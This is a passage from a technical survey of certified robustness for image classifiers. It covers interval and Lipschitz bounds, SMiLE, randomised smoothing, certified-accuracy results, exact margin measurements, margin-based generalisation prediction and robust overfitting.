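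Tighter relaxations sometimes train better networks. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found this for L2 balls and for small L∞ balls, such as ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. The tightest relaxation they tested, COAP (convex outer adversarial polytope), did best in L2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while IBP and a faster version of IBP did worst. One likely reason is that a box fits an L2 ball poorly. In d dimensions, the corners of the smallest cube around the ball are √d times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

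More recent L∞ methods combine IBP with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the verified loss and the loss at an adversarial example found by PGD. SABR applies IBP only to a smaller box inside the ball, centred on an input found by PGD. Either objective can be lower than the worst-case loss, so a low value during training no longer proves that the worst-case loss is low. A branch-and-bound checker has to provide the proof after training, and training with interval bounds helps produce a network that the checker can verify. De Palma notes that checkers fail to produce certificates in a reasonable time for networks trained with purely adversarial methods.

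### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

If g has Lipschitz constant L, an output margin of m guarantees an input margin of at least m/L. The large-margin requirement therefore holds whenever

yᵢ g(xᵢ) ≥ Lε for every i.

For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖∗, and the condition is exactly the constraint of the support vector machine. For a network, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

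The one-neuron network g(x) = 1 − 10·max(0, x − 0.9) scores 1 at the training point 0 and has a steepest slope of L = 10. The guaranteed radius is 1/10 = 0.1, although the true distance to the boundary is 1, because the guarantee is based on the steepest slope, as if it applied everywhere. Rescaling g doesn't change the guaranteed radius, but replacing g with 1 − x raises it to 1, because L drops to 1 while the boundary stays at 1.

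Any two-class classifier's score can similarly be replaced by the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on the + side and negative on the other. This signed distance changes by at most 1 per unit change in the input. If the classifier has a margin of ε, the signed distance satisfies all n inequalities with L = 1, so limiting L doesn't exclude any achievable margin in principle. In practice, losses come from networks that can't represent a suitable score and from overestimates of L.

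A network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, but the product of its layers' constants is an upper bound. In L2, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1. In the example with two neurons, the hidden and output layers each have a constant of √2, so the bound is 2, although the true constant of g is 1. Such errors multiply across the layers of a deep network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has an output margin of 10.2, but its decision boundary is only about 0.07 from the image. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

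To keep the bound tight, many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of these constants stays 1 however many layers there are. An early method, Parseval networks, adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Other methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it with a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, this matrix is a rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by a small rotation at every training step.

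The functions between the linear layers matter too, because ReLU shortens many vectors by setting negative values to zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with such norm limits cannot represent even |x| without losing slope. Taking absolute values or sorting the coordinates avoids this loss, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU networks that add each layer's input back to its output can also approximate any real-valued function with L = 1 on a bounded region. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz versions exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

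A small L doesn't by itself give useful certificates, since the scores at the training points may be close to zero. Training therefore needs a loss that rewards large output margins. With several classes, the L2 certificate is

output margin / (√2·L),

where the √2 allows for the correct score falling while its rival rises. A suitable hinge loss is max(0, √2·Lε − output margin), and it reaches zero once the certificate covers the required margin.

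These proofs also assume exact arithmetic and a valid upper bound on L. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a matrix can lengthen a vector, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one widely cited method. The software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. They also caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

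### Enclosing a network between simple functions

Interval bounds and Lipschitz limits both depend on every layer of the network. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) makes the proof independent of most of the network. A complicated part computes features from the input, and a linear output layer turns them into a score. Two simple functions of the input set lower and upper limits for each feature, and the network clips the feature to that range.

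A checker can then ignore the complicated part and let the features take any values within their limits. If no combination of values violates the required property, the network satisfies it. A violation is inconclusive, because the complicated part may never produce that combination. The check takes polynomial time when the limits are linear and the property consists of linear inequalities. Training alternates between finding counterexamples and adjusting the output layer, which is another form of constraint generation.

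Francobaldi and Lombardi did not consider robustness within balls around data points, arguing that true robustness should account for the distribution of inputs, which is usually unknown. In 2025, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Andrea Lodi extended the method, under the name SMiLE, to properties that compare two inputs anywhere in the input space. For robustness, the property is that any two inputs within an L∞ distance of ε have scores that differ by at most a constant c. Training adds an increasing penalty for the current counterexample, and a final repair phase continues until a solver proves that none is left.

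In a test on MNIST, SMiLE trained 15 networks to recognize whether a digit is a zero, using five values of ε from 0.01 to 0.1 and three values of c (0.75, 1 and 1.25). All 15 ended with a proof of the property. The comparison method, CROWN-IBP, trains on bounds that combine IBP with a tighter relaxation called CROWN. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images, with the SMiLE results averaged over the values of c.

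| ε (L∞) | Training method | Unperturbed | 100-step PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | CROWN-IBP | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | SMiLE | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 66.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | SMiLE | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.6% |

The ordinary network's certified accuracy is zero because it has no way to certify its predictions, which doesn't mean that every image has an adversarial example. SMiLE was less accurate than CROWN-IBP, but it classified and certified all the images in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP, and took about half as long to train.

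This property limits how much the score can change but doesn't by itself prevent the label from changing, and the same is true of the similar property that Chen and colleagues enforced on their rule-based classifiers. The label is certain only if the score is above c or below −c, and the system issues a warning for all other inputs. To enforce the large-margin requirement, training would also have to ensure that yᵢ g(xᵢ) > c for every training point.

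Because the feature limits in this test were linear functions of the image, the deep network predicts the same label as a linear classifier on every image with a certificate, as long as the limits don't cross, which training discourages. Under that condition, the highest and lowest scores that the limits allow for an image are both linear functions of the image. These two scores differ by at most c, because the property also covers pairs of identical inputs and the checker lets the features of each copy vary separately within their limits. The lowest allowed score is therefore positive when the network's score is above c and negative when it is below −c. A linear classifier may be good enough for recognizing zeros, but harder tasks would probably need more flexible limits, which make the check slower.

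### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier into a new one. To label x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to x many times and takes the base classifier's most frequent answer. With two classes, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, the label cannot change within an L2 radius of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The formula works because averaging over the noise limits how quickly p can change, however steep the base classifier's score is.

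The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the base network can still have a boundary very close to a training point. It also holds only with a stated probability, because the software estimates p from a sample. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, with thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image.

### The best certified accuracies

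Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate at radius ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under attack. Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks, including BRONet, an orthogonal network from 2025. The certificates in the table are for L2. Some networks were also trained on generated images.

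| Test set | Network | Generated images | Unperturbed | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
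| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Another LipNeXt network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

Without generated images, an older network called AOL had a higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, at 49.0%, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 71.6%. Part of LipNeXt's lead is due to its size, since the LipNeXt network in the second row has 256 million parameters and BRONet has 68 million. A LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters was about as accurate as BRONet on unperturbed images, and its certified accuracy was 0.6 to 3.4 points higher. At the two larger radii, this smaller network also had a higher certified accuracy than the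 256-million-parameter one. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline in certified accuracy for still larger networks to overfitting on a small dataset, and use the generated images to counter it.

These radii are small when measured in L∞. An L2 certificate at radius r guarantees an L∞ margin of r/√d, so on CIFAR-10 a certificate at 36/255 guarantees 0.65/255, and one at 108/255 guarantees less than 2/255. Both are well below the 8/255 that adversarial training commonly uses.

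For L∞, Kaulen and colleagues argue against naming a single best certified accuracy at each ε, because every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and a ranking depends on which setting the researchers report. They searched automatically for the best trade-offs and found settings for most methods that beat earlier published results on both measures. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. They also found that recent progress was much smaller than the original papers had claimed, particularly at larger radii.

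### What the proof costs in accuracy

A low certified accuracy could simply mean that the bounds are loose. To test whether certified training also produces worse classifiers, De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared it with adversarial training under the same attack, a stronger version of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2/255 in L∞ and 36/255 in L2, the best certified method's error was up to 25 percentage points higher on unperturbed images and up to 15 points higher on attacked ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. On MNIST in L∞, however, certified training had the lower error under attack.

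They also experimented with points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, where the right answer is known. The spheres were 20 apart, so a classifier with a margin of 10 exists. In one test, they allowed only perturbations of up to 5 along a chosen number of random perpendicular directions, so they could find the worst perturbation almost exactly. As they added directions, perturbations could point more directly at the other sphere, and certified training fell further behind, eventually by 25 points on unperturbed inputs and 45 points on perturbed ones. Since a classifier could have met the requirement, the failure came from the training method.

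De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that unstable neurons cause the gap. Relaxations are loosest for these neurons, and larger perturbations make more neurons unstable. A good bound may require giving up neurons that switch near the data, but a network needs such neurons to draw a complicated boundary. The evidence for this is mostly correlational.

Proponents of certified training reply that these comparisons used older methods. De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested four methods that train on relaxations alone, whereas SABR, MTL-IBP and similar methods achieve better trade-offs by adding adversarial examples. Kaulen and colleagues' results suggest that poor tuning made even some of the newer methods look worse than they are. De Palma proposes training a certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. He reports significantly better trade-offs on standard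 image benchmarks, and far more certificates than the adversarially trained network can obtain. But he concedes that provable robustness still greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, and that the best certified networks have a worse trade-off than adversarially trained ones.

In L2, the accuracy lost on unperturbed images now depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reached 92.7% accuracy on these images, close to the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues reported for ordinary training, although LipNeXt also trained on generated images. On ImageNet, its accuracy on unperturbed images was 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, while the ordinary network of Elsayed and colleagues had reached about 78% in 2018.

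Larger networks and more data may raise certified accuracy further. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 brought no gain. More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. At that rate, ten such gains would take about a thousand times as much data.

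## Measured margins and what they say about new inputs

After training, one can measure the distance from a given input to a network's decision boundary, however the network was trained. A search for the nearest boundary point can overestimate this distance. Exact solvers compute the true distance, and so the size of the overestimate, but they work only on small networks.

### Exact distances on small networks

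Marro and Lombardi compared the two kinds of distance and published the results as a dataset called UG100. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained nine networks per dataset, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image and network, they ran seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, FGSM and random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example in L∞. They then used a solver based on mixed-integer programming to find the nearest adversarial example and prove that no other was closer.

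With thorough settings, the attacks overestimated the average distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the overestimates were 4.65% and 2.04%, and the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The thorough experiment, including the solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

Single attacks estimated the distance less accurately than the pool. With thorough settings, PGD alone overestimated it by 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10, and FGSM by 44% and 32%. Random noise changed the label only at about 5 times the true distance on MNIST and 13 times on CIFAR-10, so a network can withstand a lot of noise even when a boundary is close to the input.

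The error also depended on how the network was trained. The table gives the average overestimate of the seven attacks with thorough settings.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% | 2.48% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% | 4.34% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% | 8.76% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% | 4.42% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% | 3.17% |
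| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% | 3.10% |

In all six cases, the attacks overestimated the distance more on the adversarially trained network. Comparisons based on attacks therefore slightly exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training, at least on networks like these.

The errors are regular enough to correct. Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that converts the attack distance into a cautious estimate, meant to exceed the true distance for only 1% of images. On images not used for the fit, the estimate was too high for 0.9% to 1.3% of images in 35 of 36 tests, and for about 4% in the other. But fitting the line requires exact distances for the same network, which nobody has for large networks.

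The results are good evidence that a varied set of attacks estimates distances well on small networks, but weaker evidence about large ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were only 48% to 56% accurate, far less accurate than the networks people use. Marro and Lombardi also left out cases where the solver did not prove that it had found the nearest adversarial example. These were 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and 44% for one of the networks. If images that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the true average error is higher than reported.

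A small average error doesn't guarantee a small error on any single image. Brooks and colleagues' tests with AutoAttack showed how wrong a single search can be on a larger network.

### How distances change during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to measure distances to the decision boundary after every epoch of training. They did this for 1,000 randomly chosen images from the training and test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

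Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance from an image to the boundary jumped during the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training, even while the test error was still falling. The distances were about the same for training and test images. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distances also shrank as training went on.

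With adversarial training, the average distance stayed relatively high and declined much less. DeepFool may overestimate distances more on adversarially trained networks, as the attacks did in UG100. But errors of that size would not explain a large difference between the two kinds of training.

Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting or a lack of capacity explains the decline under ordinary training. Overfitting should raise the test error, but the test error was falling. A lack of capacity seems unlikely because the same architectures kept larger distances under adversarial training. This second argument is incomplete, since a network may keep larger distances by giving up accuracy. The decline fits the theory of Vardi and colleagues, in which gradient training can end with a small input margin.

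The training data would allow larger margins than these. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Coenraad Mouton measured input margins on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a more precise optimisation method. A training point's margin was typically about a tenth of its distance to the nearest training point with a different label. Wider networks had larger average margins. Giving some training images wrong labels reduced the margins of the correctly labelled images as well.

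### From training points to new inputs

For linear classifiers, a large margin on the training points limits the error on new inputs. Vapnik proved a simple bound of this kind for the hard-margin support vector machine without the constant b. Let R be the L2 length of the longest training input and γ the machine's L2 margin.

In leave-one-out testing, we remove one training point, retrain the machine on the others, test it on the removed point, and repeat this for every point. Removing a point that is not a support vector changes nothing, so the machine can misclassify only support vectors. We can show from the dual problem that any point it misclassifies must have had a multiplier of at least 1/R² in the original solution. The multipliers sum to ‖w‖² = 1/γ², so the machine can misclassify at most (R/γ)² removed points.

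If the points are independent draws from one distribution, a removed point is no different from a new input. The expected error on new inputs, after training on n − 1 points, is therefore at most the average of

(R/γ)² / n.

If the longest input is 10 times the margin and there are 10,000 training points, the bound is 1%. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, so it can be useful even when the inputs have thousands of them.

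The bound also implies that a linear classifier can't have a large margin on a large set of random labels. Its error on new inputs would be 50%, so the average of (R/γ)² would have to be at least n/2.

No such bound on the input margin can hold for all classifiers, because the nearest-neighbour rule reaches the largest possible margin even with random labels. The networks of Egosi and colleagues can get arbitrarily close to that margin, again for any labels. A bound for networks must therefore also account for how complicated the network's function is.

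In 2017, Peter Bartlett and colleagues normalized the output margin by dividing it by a measure of complexity related to the network's Lipschitz constant. The ratio resembles m/L, the guaranteed lower bound on the input margin, where m is the output margin and L is the Lipschitz constant. Networks trained on random labels have smaller ratios, as expected, because they can't generalize to new inputs.

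*Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers under the Hard Margin Condition* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) uses "margin" in a different sense. Its "hard margin condition" limits the noise in the labels, not how close a trained network's boundary can be to the training points. It requires one label to be clearly more likely than the other at every input, for example at least 90% likely. If the label probabilities are also smooth enough, the network's error approaches the lowest possible error very quickly as the training set grows.

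### Predicting the generalisation gap

Even without a useful bound, measured margins might predict how well a network performs on new inputs. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) tested this on 756 networks by trying to predict each one's generalisation gap, the difference between its accuracy on training and test data.

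They computed the linearised distance from each correctly classified training point to the decision boundary, both at the input and at three hidden layers. Rescaling a hidden layer's outputs can change these distances without changing any prediction, so they divided each distance by the overall spread of that layer's outputs.

They summarized the distances at each layer with five numbers, including the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula to the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers. The table shows how much of the variation in the gap each set of measurements explained, adjusted for the number of measurements, where 1 is a perfect fit.

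| Measurements | Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | Residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances at four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Distances at the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output margins scaled as by Bartlett and colleagues | 0.73 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient-based margins at the input | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

When Jiang and colleagues fitted the four-layer formula on 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest, it still explained 81% to 96% of the variation in the gap. The gradient-based input margins did worse in this test than predicting the average gap for every network.

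Jiang and colleagues also compared two networks with nearly perfect training accuracy and test accuracies of 55.2% and 85.1%. The more accurate one had larger margins at the hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input. This fits the other results, in which most of the information about the gap between training and test accuracy came from the hidden layers.

### When the prediction fails

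Mouton's thesis tests the method on 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, in eight groups, each trained on one dataset with varying settings. With the 20 numbers of Jiang and colleagues, or 15 in the groups with the shallowest networks, the formula explained more than 90% of the variation in three groups but did worse than predicting the average in three others. Part of the problem was overfitting, since one group had only 21 networks to fit the formula on. With two numbers per layer, the formula did better than predicting the average in every group, but it explained about a third of the variation or less in two of them.

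Mouton also ranked the networks in each group by their average margin, without fitting a formula. He scored the ranking with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Input margins had an average score of 0.24, which means they put about 62% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. In two groups the score was negative, so networks with larger input margins tended to be less accurate there.

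Hidden margins scored between 0.35 and 0.51, depending on the choice of layers. The first layer alone did best, although Jiang and colleagues had found that combining several layers was important. The two results are compatible because a fitted formula can learn how much weight to give each layer, while a plain average weights them all equally. But choosing the layer or the weights reliably requires networks whose test accuracy is already known.

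The input margin seems to be a poor predictor of accuracy, however precisely one measures it. Replacing the linearised distance at the input with a version of DeepFool raised the average score only from 0.24 to 0.26. Using smaller steps, which find closer boundary points, lowered it to 0.19.

One reason is that the closest boundary point is often an input that would never occur naturally. In MNIST, the pixels along the border are black in every training image. A network may change its prediction when those pixels change slightly, but this doesn't affect its accuracy on ordinary digits. *Input margins can predict generalization too* therefore searches for the boundary only in the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. These restricted distances predicted generalisation better than ordinary input margins and generally better than hidden margins.

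The restricted distance does not help check the large-margin requirement. The search leaves out most directions, so the measured distance can be large even when an adversarial example is very close. The directions that matter for accuracy on natural images can be quite different from the ones an attacker uses.

### Robust overfitting

A large margin on the training points could still help against attacks on new inputs, even if it is a poor predictor of ordinary accuracy. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that beyond a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling substantially while the loss on perturbed test images rises. They call this robust overfitting and contrast it with ordinary training of deep networks, where overfitting tends to be mild.

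A simple remedy is to stop training early. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 perturbations of up to 128/255, using an earlier version reduced robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time. Some apparent progress in adversarial training may therefore have come from comparing new methods with networks that had trained for too long.

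The later version of the network has a lower loss on perturbed training images and may be closer to satisfying the large-margin requirement, but the earlier version is more robust on new images. Anyone who needs robustness on new inputs should therefore use held-out images to decide when to stop training.

Later methods tried to reduce the overfitting itself. Dongxian Wu and colleagues proposed perturbing the weights as well as the images during training, so that the network must keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. Others added training data, including generated images, as Hu and colleagues did in certified training.

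### When the true class changes inside the ball

The requirement assumes that every input in the ball around a training point belongs to the same class as that point. If the true class changes inside the ball, a classifier that meets the requirement must make mistakes there.

For example, take a + point at 3 and a − point at −3, and suppose the true label is + for inputs above 2 and − for inputs below 2. A classifier with its boundary at 2 is always right, but its margin is only 1. With ε = 2, every classifier that meets the requirement must wrongly label the inputs between 1 and 2 as +. We can't detect this problem from the training points alone, because they are 6 apart and allow a margin of up to 3.

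Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens with real images. They made small changes to MNIST digits until human labellers saw a different digit, but adversarially trained and certified networks kept the original label. Some of the changes were within a network's certified radius, so the certificate correctly guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same, even though that label was now wrong. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples also made the networks more prone to this kind of error.

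The common MNIST radius of ε = 0.3 is small enough for some classifier to meet the requirement on the training set, but that alone doesn't show that every image within that radius of a training image still looks like the same digit.

A small ε usually avoids requiring the same label for two images whose true classes differ. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, people would rarely see a different object in the changed image. But a smaller ε also means that the guarantee covers fewer changes, and the point closest to a true change of class limits ε for all the others.

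A separate ε for each point removes that limit. In the example, the + point is 1 from the true change of class and the − point is 5. With these distances as their radii, the boundary at 2 satisfies both constraints and makes no mistakes, whereas a common ε could not exceed 1. But for real images, nobody knows these distances. Ding and colleagues' training method uses a separate radius for each point, but bases it on the network's current boundary, which may be in the wrong place.
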